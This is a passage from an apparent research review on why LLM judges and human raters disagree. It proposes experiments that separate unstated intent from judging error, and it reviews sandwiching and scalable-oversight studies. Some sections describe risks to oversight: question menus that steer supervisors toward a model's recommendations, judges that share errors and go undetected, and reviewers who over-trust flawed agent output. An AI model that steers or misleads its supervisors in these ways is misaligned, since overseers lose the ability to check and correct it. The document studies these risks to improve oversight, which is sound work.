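The judges flagged 40% of replies on average. Two judges flagging at random at that rate would both flag a reply 16% of the time and both pass it 36% of the time, so they would agree 52% of the time. The judges actually agreed 72.3% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.723 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.42. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement.

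Differences in strictness explain only part of the disagreement. Claude and o3 disagreed on 32.5% of the replies. Their flag rates imply that Claude alone flagged about 22.5% and o3 alone about 10%, so neither was simply the stricter judge. In one example, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the reply supplied one. Claude flagged the reply as inaccurate because it left out well-established theories, while o3 passed it because it contained nothing false. In another, o3 flagged an explanation of how banks assess loans because it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice, while Claude passed it as educational.

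The researchers attribute most of the disagreements to different interpretations of the rules, not to oversights. They base this conclusion on the judges' written explanations, which may not show how a model reached its verdict. They designed the requests to put two values in conflict, so judges would probably agree more often on ordinary requests.

Even when a criterion is clear, judges may still have to decide how strictly to apply it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes cases in which model judges gave very different scores to replies that directly violated explicit criteria. Stating how much each violation should lower the score might help in such cases.

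Kappa values from different studies are hard to compare. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four model judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether answers were faithful to their sources, but kappa was only 0.38, because one verdict was so common that chance alone would produce 74.7% agreement. Kappa also depends on whether near misses get partial credit. In *IatroBench* (2026), the same ratings by two physicians give a kappa of 0.33 if only exact matches count, and 0.58 or 0.79 under two common ways of giving partial credit. The 71% agreement between GDPval's experts can't be ranked against any of these figures unless we know the chance agreement and how near misses were counted.

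### When judges agree on one reading

Judges can agree closely even when an instruction is unclear, because they may all fill a gap in the same way. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Every grader had the question, the reference answer and the official grading rules.

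Three of the answers reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. The rules don't specify how much this omission matters. One examiner treated the reasoning as unusable and gave the answers 1, 1 and 2 out of 10. The other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8. On the other 12 answers, the examiners agreed with one another almost as closely as the three main model judges did.

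None of the 26 models consistently graded the three answers as the strict examiner did. The researchers group 22 of them with the two lenient examiners, but that count includes every model that averaged 5 or more. Only 16 models averaged between 6 and 8, and some of the others treated the reasoning as merely acceptable, a compromise between the two readings.

This study is small, with three contested answers, all to the same question, and two examiners out of three may not represent the majority of the profession. But it illustrates a danger in choosing a model judge by how well it agrees with a panel of people. The chosen judge will tend to share the panel's most common reading, and adding more models that share it will make the verdict look more certain without showing that the reading is right. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) also found that when several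 ratings were defensible, a judge that looked best under one way of collecting people's ratings could be among the worst under another.

### Labels and causes

Deciding why two judges disagreed also takes judgment. *Diverging Preferences* checked its list of ten causes by having three of its researchers label the same 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. That is respectable for a task with so many possible combinations of labels, but other researchers could reasonably have put the share of underspecified tasks well above or below a fifth. For example, one researcher might attribute a preference for a short complaints summary to the judge's taste for brevity, while another might attribute it to the judge's guess that the leaders are busy.

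The HealthBench categories are more trustworthy in one respect, because physicians assigned them separately from the judgments the study analysed. But conversations with missing context may differ in other ways that also produce disagreement. Their criteria may have been harder to apply, and the main comparison didn't hold the criteria constant. Models may also write more mediocre replies when they lack context, and Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed most about replies of middling quality. If that explains the disagreement, giving judges more context won't make them agree about the same mediocre replies.

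More context could also give judges something new to disagree about. Once the manager explains that the leaders need to decide whether to replace the courier, judges may move from arguing about figures and cases to arguing about whether the evidence justifies a replacement. Having judges assess the same work with and without the missing context would test this.

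## An experiment that separates ambiguity from judging error

When two judges disagree, their verdicts alone don't show whether they read the complaints request differently or one of them made a mistake. HealthBench physicians disagreed more when context was missing, but nobody then supplied the context to see what changed, and Auspurg and Brüderl narrowed the football question only after the teams had finished. An experiment can separate these explanations by giving all the judges the same finished work, some with the original instruction and others with the manager's intent added.

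### What the judges see

The researchers start with requests from people who need the work done, and ask each person to write down what they want before any work exists. AI systems then do the work from the original request alone. If they also saw the written intent, their work would improve, and judges might agree more often just because good work is easier to judge.

Several judges decide whether each piece is acceptable. For each judge, the researchers randomly choose which pieces come with a statement of the intent. No judge should see the same piece both with and without it, because a judge who has read that the manager wanted cases can't forget it.

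Each judge gets some pieces twice, far enough apart that the judge probably won't remember the first verdict. Other pieces have a known verdict that is the same under every plausible reading of the instructions. For example, a page describing complaints that the company never received should fail, and an accurate page with figures, cases and recommendations should pass if the manager would accept it under every reading. The experiment needs both pages that should pass and pages that should fail, because a judge who rejected everything would catch every bad page.

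| Comparison | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| The same work, with and without the intent | How much the unstated intent adds to disagreement |
| Different judges, all given the intent | What remains, including mistakes, taste and strictness |
| The same judge and the same piece, twice | The judge's inconsistency |
| A verdict and the known answer | Mistakes, including those that every judge makes |

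Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, provide a simple model of what repeats and known answers add. They treat a person's label for an item as a sum:

label = true value + error from the item's difficulty + the person's stable tendency + momentary noise

When the same person labels the same item again, only the noise changes, so repeated labels measure the noise. The true value and the difficulty error both belong to the item, so more judges and more repeats improve the estimate of their sum but can't separate them. Separating them requires a known answer. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about panels of model judges. If the judges share an error, you can't detect it from their scores without an outside reference or further assumptions.

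It is worth having judges score the same work more than once, because some are inconsistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, which had two small, older models score the same replies 50 times, just under half of the variation in scores came from the judges' own inconsistency. Other judges are much steadier. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) compared five judges and found that their scores differed most for middling work, with a standard deviation of up to 4.23 points, while a judge who scored the same thing twice typically varied by about 0.5. The paper takes this as a sign of real ambiguity in what the judges were scoring. But a judge with a fixed misconception would also repeat its scores, so repeats alone can't separate ambiguity from judging error.

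It also helps to ask judges, after each verdict, which reading they applied and whether they could defend the opposite verdict. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* recommends letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, since a forced choice hides cases where they consider more than one reasonable. A judge who marks both "pass" and "fail" has noticed that the request can reasonably be read in more than one way.

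### A worked model

Suppose (a constructed case) that a page satisfies reading A but not reading B. Without further information, 70% of judges assume A and 30% assume B. Each judge then reaches the wrong verdict for their reading 10% of the time. A judge passes the page by assuming A and judging correctly, or by assuming B and making a mistake:

P(pass) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

Two judges disagree when one passes the page and the other fails it, which happens 2 × 0.66 × 0.34 = 44.9% of the time. If the researchers tell the judges that the manager meant A, each judge passes the page 90% of the time, and disagreement falls to 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. If judges never made mistakes but still had to guess the intent, they would disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time.

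| Disagreement between two judges | No mistakes | 10% of verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intent not stated | 42% | 44.9% |
| Reading A stated | 0% | 18% |

The two causes don't add up, since 42% and 18% make 60%. The difference arises because a mistake can hide a difference in reading. If one judge assumes A and passes the page, and the other assumes B but passes it by mistake, they agree. With r for the disagreement that different readings would cause alone and e for the disagreement that mistakes would cause alone, the total is:

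r + e − 2re = 0.42 + 0.18 − 2 × 0.42 × 0.18 = 0.449

Attributing some percentage of disagreement to ambiguity is therefore misleading. An organisation that trained its judges to make no mistakes but left the intent unstated would reduce disagreement by only 2.9 points, and might conclude that the training wasn't worthwhile. The same training would reduce disagreement by 18 points if the intent were clear. Reporting all four cells of the table avoids this problem.

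If judges stick to their reading and make mistakes at random, they contradict themselves on 18% of the repeats in both conditions. If they pick a reading afresh each time, they contradict themselves on 44.9% of the repeats when the intent is unstated. If they stick to their reading and their mistakes come from fixed misconceptions, they never contradict themselves, but the known-answer pages still show that 10% of verdicts are wrong.

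The choice of pages also affects how much stating the intent appears to help. Judges would disagree 18% of the time on a page that satisfies both A and B, whether or not they knew the intent. If half the pages were like this, average disagreement without the intent would be about 31%, and stating the intent would seem to help only half as much. The researchers should report results separately for pages on which the readings call for different verdicts.

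A small set of known-answer pages won't be enough. If judges get 10 of 100 verdicts on these pages wrong, their true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. Mistakes alone could then produce anywhere from 10% to 30% disagreement, which is too wide a range to be very useful.

### The nearest existing experiment

The closest published study is *Contextualized Evaluations*, in which Malaviya and colleagues began by measuring how common underspecified queries are. They took 3,580 queries from five benchmarks, most of them from Chatbot Arena, where people chat with two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. GPT-4o labeled 76% of the queries open-ended, 19% subjective, 18% incomplete and 2% ambiguous, and a query could have more than one label.

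Many open-ended queries have answers that would satisfy almost anyone, so 76% is too high as an estimate of underspecification. A better estimate is 53%, the share of queries (1,881) that three models all labeled as needing more context for a good reply. That figure still depends on the models' standard for what is necessary. People who checked a sample of the models' proposed follow-up questions considered about 76% of them important.

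For each of the 1,881 queries, the researchers had a model invent a user's answers to the follow-up questions. Someone planning a holiday in Switzerland, for example, might have a mid-range budget and be travelling with family. Judges then chose between replies from two models under one of three conditions: neither the models nor the judges saw these answers, only the judges saw them, or both did. Three people judged each of 100 examples for three pairs of models in all three conditions, giving 2,700 human ratings. Five model judges also rated the replies.

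The reported gain in agreement is 3 to 10 percentage points, but this includes cases where the replies had changed. The next table shows only the comparison that keeps the replies fixed. Agreement here is the average share of judges who sided with the majority.

| Replies compared | People, without context | People, with context | Model judges, without context | Model judges, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
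| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 68.0% | 78.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 64.0% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 73.2% | 81.0% |

All the gains for model judges are statistically significant, but none of the gains for people are. The percentages also look high partly because judges choosing at random would often agree. If three people each choose between two replies by flipping a coin, all three agree a quarter of the time and two agree the rest of the time, so on average 75% of them pick the most common answer. Allowing ties lowers this, to 63% if people choose all three options equally often. The human scores are therefore hard to tell from chance with or without context. Five judges flipping coins would average about 69%, so the model judges seem to have moved from roughly chance to clearly above it.

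The rankings show a similar split. Without context, model judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 53% to 39%. With context, they preferred GPT-4o by 54% to 46%, even though the replies were the same. The model judges' other two rankings also reversed, one of them from a virtual tie. None of the human rankings reversed until the models being compared also saw the context and wrote different replies.

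Context also changed the reasons judges gave. The share that mentioned surface features such as style, tone and length fell by 5 to 7 points, and more judges mentioned relevance and correctness. One would expect this if judges fall back on style when they don't know what the user wants, though a model classified the reasons.

The study had no repeated items and no known answers, so it can't show how much of the remaining disagreement was error. All the models it compared date from 2024, although the journal version appeared in 2025. There doesn't seem to be a direct replication with newer models.

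The closest later test is *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), which collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model judge scored the same replies with and without a profile of the user. For highly vulnerable users, adding the profile lowered the average safety score from about 5 out of 7 to about 3. This confirms that context can change verdicts on newer models' work, but with only one judge, the study can't show whether judges agree. The researchers also didn't formally check the scores against human ratings. Without a profile, the judge had to consider a generic user, so both scores could be right.

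An older experiment shows that context can increase disagreement. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) asked people to mark the whole range of ratings they would accept for how similar two words were, or how toxic an online comment was. A wide range meant the person found the item ambiguous, and little overlap between ranges meant people disagreed. Adding context, such as the message a comment replied to, narrowed the ranges by 21% to 26% for the most ambiguous tenth of items. But adding it to every item increased disagreement by 2% on word similarity and 4% on toxicity.

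The gains for the most ambiguous items are uncertain. Each task had only 50 items, so the most ambiguous tenth is five items, and some of those probably looked extreme only by chance. Having people rate those items again without context would show how much of the change came from the context.

### Disagreement under fixed rules

Customer service tests are a good place to see what disagreement remains after the rules are fixed, because the agent has to follow a written policy. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 conversations on tau2-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and compared four ways of scoring them:

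- the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database and the agent's actions with a reference answer
- a model judge that read the conversation and knew what the customer wanted
- the same judge with the policy as well
- a simple rule that checked whether the agent had changed the database when it should have, and left it alone when it shouldn't.

The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of conversations but agreed with the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2%. It passed 92% of the conversations that the benchmark failed. Not all of this disagreement is judging error, since the judge read a transcript and the benchmark's scoring used the database, but it does show that a judge's consistency is weak evidence of its accuracy.

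Two people labelled 120 of the conversations, with the policy, the transcript and the agent's actions in front of them. They agreed 84% of the time on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, but only 65% on whether it had followed the policy. They then met and decided to judge compliance by the final state of the database, ignoring missteps that the agent had corrected. When they judged again, agreement on compliance rose to 74%.

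The fixed policy had evidently left a question open, and settling it removed about a quarter of the disagreement. That figure may overstate the improvement, because both people now called more conversations compliant, which raised the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was still only 0.31. The two people were Im and a colleague, so outsiders might have disagreed more.

Im's comparison of the judge with and without the policy is a small version of the experiment proposed here, with the conversations' labels serving as known answers. In 11 conversations, the agent made a change that the policy forbade. GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11, with or without the policy. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, passed six without the policy and none with it. But with the policy it also failed 40 of the 55 entirely correct conversations, compared with 11 without it, which a test using only the forbidden changes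 would not have shown.

The simple rule also caught all 11 and failed only two of the 55. Applying it requires knowing whether each request should change the database, and it can't detect whether the change was the right one.

### Tracing each disagreement to its source

Averages don't tell the researchers what to do about a particular piece of work. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, proposes that judges first record separate verdicts on each criterion, with no pressure to agree. An adjudicator then assigns each disagreement to one of four sources. In the complaints case, they might look like this:

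| Source | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Error in applying the rules | A judge misread the 8% rise as 80% | Correct the verdict |
| Different information | Only one judge had seen the previous summary | Give both judges the same information |
| Defect in the item | "Last quarter" could mean two periods | Clarify the request |
| Conflict between criteria | A vivid case helps the leaders but could identify a customer | Record the conflict, or let the manager decide |

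If the adjudicator can't settle an item, Reynolds would keep it and mark it as ambiguous. The proposal is untested. Reynolds alone labelled the pilot, and the planned human panel hadn't started when the paper appeared in July 2026. Different adjudicators may also assign the same dispute to different sources, much as researchers differed when applying the list of ten causes.

The experiment can give the adjudicator better evidence. A disagreement that disappears when judges learn the intent probably came from missing information. If a judge reverses their own verdict when repeating the same judgment, carelessness or indecision is the more likely cause.

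Judges can also review their own verdicts. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), people labelled whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their choices. They then checked their own labels and one another's. Many items that had seemed to have several valid labels ended up with one, because the others were mistakes. The number of items with several labels fell more after people checked one another's labels, but people doing this may reject a reasonable minority reading just because they hadn't thought of it.

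### Making the comparison fair

Stating the intent may also make the work easier to check. Judges who are given "Three cases, one page, no names" know exactly where to look. Suppose this also halves their error rate to 5%. Disagreement then falls from 44.9% to 9.5%, and the researchers would attribute the full 35.4-point drop to clearer intent, which accounts for only 26.9 points. They can detect this by comparing errors on the known-answer pages in both conditions. Better still, they can give some judges a checking aid, such as verified totals, without stating the intent. This would fill in another part of the table in the worked model.

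Extra text of any kind might make judges more careful or more distracted, so some judges should receive irrelevant background of the same length. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested irrelevant context on model judges of safety and found that it barely affected most of them.

Judges may also ignore what the researchers tell them. Reynolds describes a benchmark in which model judges received altered definitions of safety and changed 5% of their verdicts on average, although applying the definitions faithfully would have changed over 15%. To test for this, the researchers can tell some judges that the manager meant B. In the worked model, this should reduce the share of judges who pass the page from 90% to 10%. If the share hardly changes, the judges aren't using the stated intent.

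A judge who is given context may merely tick off the points it states. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, people who saw the context had to mark whether each reply met every point before choosing the better one. When the replies met different numbers of points, 79% to 82% of them sided with the majority. The context may have helped them understand the user, or they may have just counted ticks.

The researchers can remedy this by stating the intent as a purpose, such as "I want the leaders to understand what went wrong for these customers", and asking judges for an overall verdict before any details. They can also include a page that meets every stated point but is still useless, perhaps because all three cases concern the same misprinted label. Judges who pass it are probably checking the stated points without considering whether the page serves its purpose.

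Invented context may be unrealistic. People considered about 90% of the answer options in *Contextualized Evaluations* realistic, but nine such answers combined may not describe a realistic person. Context that the requester wrote down beforehand is better. Earlier messages from real conversations are another good source. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) reports that leaving them out materially changed a model's answer in about 45% of cases. If neither is available, researchers can ask people what they would normally mention, as Kempermann and colleagues did with 100 regular users of language models for each topic.

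The hardest problem is that judges can agree and still be wrong. In the worked model, disagreement falls to 18% whether the researchers tell judges that the manager meant A or that the manager meant B, even though one of those is wrong. Adding judges doesn't help either. If the manager meant B and nobody says so, a majority of three judges wrongly passes the page 73% of the time, compared with 66% for a single judge. In the Thai bar exam study, the three main model judges shared the lenient reading, and Akarajaradwong and colleagues put their agreement at 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.36 for the human examiners.

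High agreement can also hide the failures that matter most. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical case in which a model judge and clinicians agree on 90 of 100 medical notes. If only five notes are unsafe, the judge can miss all five, raise five false alarms and still reach 90% agreement. They recommend reviewing a random sample of agreements as well as the disagreements, because the judge and clinicians may have made the same mistake. The reviewers shouldn't see the earlier verdicts, which could sway them.

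The manager is the natural person to judge whether the complaints summary is what they wanted. But the manager may not notice a wrong figure, so an analyst with access to the records should check the facts separately. If the manager likes the summary but the analyst finds an error, the researchers should record both verdicts, since a single pass or fail would mix the two questions again.

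## Testing oversight when the supervisor cannot fully state the goal

A sandwiching experiment relies on an expert to judge whether the non-experts succeeded. For the complaints summary, the head of customer service may know far more than the manager about good summaries, but only the manager knows what this one is for. So an experiment on this kind of task has to measure whether supervisors got what they wanted, even if they couldn't fully state it.

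### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues gave people multiple-choice questions from two datasets, MMLU and QuALITY, and a chat model to consult. The MMLU questions come largely from practice exams for students and professionals. The QuALITY questions are about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes for each, which isn't enough to read the story.

| Share of questions answered correctly | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
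|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, answers pooled by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

These results come from four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each task, who had scored 84% and 89% without help and so didn't need the model. They also revealed the right answer after each question, which nobody can do for a real supervisor. Even so, when the pooled answer had the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU.

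Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that people did worse on MMLU questions when they talked to the model for more than one turn. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. In their own experiment, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, chosen so that the model alone got 75% right. With the model's help, people got 71% right.

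If people helped in 2022 mainly because they knew facts the model didn't, that advantage will shrink as models learn more. Knowledge of intent is a different kind of advantage, because a manager always starts out knowing something about what they want from the complaints summary that the model doesn't.

### The assumption that fails

Bowman and colleagues assume that the experts have all the skills and knowledge needed to judge the work, and that their evaluation is therefore the best supervision available. This assumption fails when success depends on what the non-expert wants. An expert who supervised the model according to their own idea of a good summary might get one that the manager rejects.

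The experts still shouldn't help the non-experts during the experiment. But they now need information from the non-experts, because they can't judge the result without learning what the non-experts wanted.

### A tree of closed questions

In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a sandwiching experiment of this kind. The non-expert makes a short request for a website, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". The model has to write a product requirements document, which describes what the website should do.

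The system first turns the request into a tree of topics. Its five main branches are the sections of the document: product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements (such as speed and security), business rules, and user experience. It then works through the topics one at a time:

1. The system asks the user to choose between a few options or rank them, and to say how confident they are from 0 to 1. The user can also reply "don't care" if the question is outside their concerns, or "don't know" if they don't understand it.
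2. After a "don't know", it explains further. After a "don't care", it skips the question or tries another angle.
3. It summarises the user's preferences on that topic and adds them to a running record.
4. It revises the rest of the tree, adding, changing or removing topics to fit the record.

When no topics are left, the model writes the document from the record. In one example, a user who wanted a Spanish-language news website ranked three kinds of reader and picked data journalism from four possible strengths. The system then removed market analysis from the tree.

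The experiment had 37 test cases, each based on a real website. A language model wrote a requirements document for each site, which served as the user's hidden intent. DeepSeek-R1 played the non-expert, with that document in its prompt. About 68% of the time, it gave the answer that human annotators agreed on. A Qwen3 model took the expert's place and scored the share of the hidden requirements that the new document met. It gave half marks for requirements that the new document mentioned but didn't describe well enough.

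### What the 54% compares

The researchers compared the tree with two alternatives. In free dialogue, the same simulated user had an ordinary conversation with the model. In the other, coding tools (Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI) wrote the document directly from the request.

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no dialogue | Free dialogue | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
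| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline gain of 54% is Gemini's improvement from 0.359 with free dialogue to 0.554 with the tree. But free dialogue was a poor baseline for Gemini, since it scored lower than no dialogue. Compared with Gemini CLI, the gain is 19%. A second model, o4-mini, also had to update the tree because Gemini had trouble with its format.

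Gemini's overall scores are also puzzling. For all three coding tools, and for the tree with GPT-5 and Claude, the overall score is almost exactly the average of the five section scores. Gemini's section scores average 0.403 with free dialogue and 0.528 with the tree, a gain of 31%. Using section averages for GPT-5 reduces its gain over free dialogue from 33% to 18%. The paper doesn't explain why some overall scores differ from the section averages.

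The best evidence for the method is its 39% gain over Codex with GPT-5, which holds on either calculation. With Claude, the gain over Claude Code was only 0.021, and the user experience score fell slightly. The paper gives no error bars, and a gain that small across 37 cases could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.5 build websites from the documents. A model judge found that sites built from the documents of the method without dialogue met 34% of the requirements, while sites built from the tree's documents met 66%.

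The human test had only one user, a hired non-expert who worked through ten cases with GPT-5. The document's score rose as the person answered more questions. But the researchers had given this person the requirements, so the test shows that someone can use the menus to pass on a known intent, but not that the menus help people express their own. They also didn't compare the menus with free dialogue or a coding tool, and a document that covers more topics will usually meet more requirements anyway.

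### Intents copied from finished websites

A document reconstructed from a finished website is a questionable stand-in for what someone originally wanted. The request for a news website mentions readers in Peru, reliable reporting, and coverage of politics, economics and society. The hidden intent, based on the site of the newspaper *La República*, also includes live video, reader feedback by WhatsApp and a fact-checking service that follows an international standard. Many people who typed that request would want none of these. A real site also contains compromises and leftovers that its owners never wanted.

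The simulated user has to reply "don't care" to anything outside its document, which reveals to the system that the topic won't earn marks. A real person who hadn't thought of live video might say it was a great idea.

The score also fails to penalise unwanted additions. Suppose the user has 20 requirements. A document that meets 12 of them and adds two unwanted features scores 0.60. Another that meets 14 but adds 30 unwanted features scores 0.70, although the product it describes would be much more expensive to build and probably worse to use. The tree method includes an instruction not to introduce new features when writing the document, but the score wouldn't show whether the model followed it.

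A fairer test would use people who wanted a website of their own. They would write down what they wanted from it beforehand, and later mark every feature in the document as wanted, acceptable or unwanted. The researchers could then report the share of wishes met and the share of features that were unwanted.

### Do clarifying questions change oversight outcomes?

They can improve the work by giving the model better instructions, as the GPT-5 results suggest, but they also make people check the work less.

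The most direct evidence is an experiment in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with a list of firm requirements. An assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received a recommendation assembled from prewritten paragraphs. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke one of the requirements.

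| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, although their general trust in the assistant was about the same. They were most likely to miss a flaw in a part of the decision they had been asked about, accepting 60% of those recommendations, compared with 43% when the flaw was elsewhere. A flaw would be elsewhere if, for example, the assistant asked whether the user wanted to install a lock themselves and then recommended a suitable one that would arrive a week too late.

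With the questions, people accepted more recommendations, both good and bad. Some of the increase was justified, because the recommendations now fitted their preferences. The questions didn't make people noticeably worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones, since the gap in acceptance between the two was 22 points without questions and 24 with them.

Whether asking the questions is worthwhile depends on how common and how harmful the flaws are. If one recommendation in ten were flawed and these rates still held, then with the questions, people would accept 13.5 more correct recommendations and 1.3 more flawed ones per hundred recommendations. Asking would be worthwhile unless accepting a flawed recommendation were more than about ten times as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

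The experiment can't show whether the questions or the tailored answers made people less careful. Adding a third group that receives tailored recommendations based on preferences they gave days earlier could settle this.

### Separating better instructions from better checking

If work improves when supervisors can answer the model's questions, the model may have had better instructions, or the supervisors may have checked the work differently. A two-by-two experiment can separate these effects by randomly assigning whether the model may ask the supervisor questions and whether the supervisor gets help with checking, such as verified totals or a tool that traces each figure to the records.

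They should also save the model's first draft and have the requester judge it later against an intent written down in advance. The table shows made-up results for the complaints summary, given as the percentage of summaries that the manager would accept knowing all the facts.

| | First draft | After review, no help | After review, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Questions allowed | 55 | 60 | 75 |

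The first column isolates better instructions. Questions raise the share of acceptable drafts by 25 points before anyone has checked anything.

Comparing each draft with its reviewed version shows what checking adds. When supervisors had no help, review added 10 points without questions and 5 points with them, but there were also fewer bad drafts to repair when there were questions. If no good draft got worse, supervisors repaired nearly the same share of bad drafts in both cases, 10 of 70 (14%) without questions and 5 of 45 (11%) with them.

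With help, they repaired 20 of 70 (29%) when they answered no questions and 20 of 45 (44%) when they did. In this example, help with checking is more effective once the goal is clear. Real results could be the opposite if answering questions made people ignore the help.

The drafts that survive good questions may also have subtler faults, so to compare checking fairly, the researchers should plant the same known errors in some drafts in all four groups, as Zheng and colleagues did in their two groups.

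The help must not reveal what the requester wanted. This is hard to ensure because some tools for checking work also help the user specify the task. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a benchmark for flagging decisions by coding agents that users should verify. Flagging silent changes in what the code does helps users check the work, but the benchmark also covers requirements missing from the instructions, and flagging those helps users specify the task.

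### Who has run it

A search of work up to late 2026 found no published study with all four groups, but several cover parts of the design. Zheng and colleagues varied the questions but not the help, and Zhou and colleagues varied the questions without a separate checking stage.

Recchia and colleagues tested help that did not involve questions about intent. In their second study, 106 people saw a model's answer to each of 48 hard questions and spent about 20 minutes researching whether it was right. Half also received a list of points to research, written by the same model. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Both groups became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Poor suggestions may explain why the list didn't help, since experts thought only about 40% of the points would be useful.

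In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a written brief that stated every requirement and had them supervise a coding agent. The agent sometimes produced code with a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Even with this brief, participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 tasks, and in 79% of their failures they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

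The study *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) let people edit an agent's plan and take part in carrying it out. These two steps resemble the two halves of the design, but editing a plan is different from answering questions, and the agent ran on GPT-3.5. *FlowCheck* (2026) is a tool that helps people without programming skills specify and verify what they want from a web app. It would suit the experiment well if researchers can switch off the specification and verification features separately.

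There is little evidence on open-ended work in general. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes it as unclear whether the main scalable oversight proposals work on hard-to-supervise research tasks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

### Questions that steer the supervisor

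A model that asks questions also determines which topics come up and which answers are offered. The tree method makes answering easy, but it also makes it easy to accept the model's suggestions. In one case from the human test, the system marked some options as recommended and told the user to reply "use recommended" if unsure. The user accepted the recommendation on two of three points. The requirements called for a command-line tool and a way for other programs to connect, but the final document included neither.

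Early answers matter most because they change which questions come later. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the system could amplify an early misunderstanding and settle on the wrong goal. They trained a model to ask better questions by penalising it whenever the simulated user replied "don't care". This raised the average score with GPT-5 from 0.616 to 0.629. With real people, the same penalty could teach a model to avoid dull but important subjects, such as who may see customers' data.

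Help with checking work can also steer the people who check it. In a study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people used the same AI-written critique to rate a research paper, and they scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With so few people, the narrower range may be due to chance, but it is also what we would expect if the selection of issues in the critique shaped everyone's view.

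Researchers can measure steering by randomly varying the menu. Half of the managers might see "figures" marked as recommended, and the other half "cases". If 70% of the first group choose figures and only 40% of the second do, the label changed the choice of about three managers in ten. The same method can measure the effect of the order of the options, or of offering a menu instead of an open question.

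Researchers can also compare the manager's choice with a statement of intent written beforehand. If the manager wrote that they wanted cases but then chose figures from the menu, the researchers can ask why. The manager may have learned something useful from the menu question, such as how few complaints the records describe in detail, or may have just taken the first option.

### What the expert judge must be told

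The expert needs a written statement of the requester's intent, including which points the requester considers essential and which don't matter. The expert should judge the work against this statement before seeing the conversation, and without knowing whether the model could ask questions.

The expert should then read the conversation and judge the work again, this time against what the supervisor told the model. If the summary fits the conversation but not the written intent, the questions did not bring out what the manager wanted, or steered the manager away from it. If the manager clearly asked for cases and the summary has none, the model did not follow its instructions.

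The expert also needs the professional standards for the work, especially if the "expert" is a model. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), AI judges rated the quality of sources. With guidance from experts, a judge built with Claude Code produced rankings that had a correlation of 0.76 with the experts' own. With only a minimal description of the task, the correlation was 0.27 for Claude and 0.59 for Codex. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), model judges had a correlation of about 0.25 with a human rater when they had no reference solution, and did noticeably better when they had one. The correlation between two human raters was 0.61.

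For open-ended work, a reference solution shows only one acceptable result, so it is safer to give the expert the written intent and the standards. The manager still decides whether the summary is what they wanted, but should hear about any hidden faults first.

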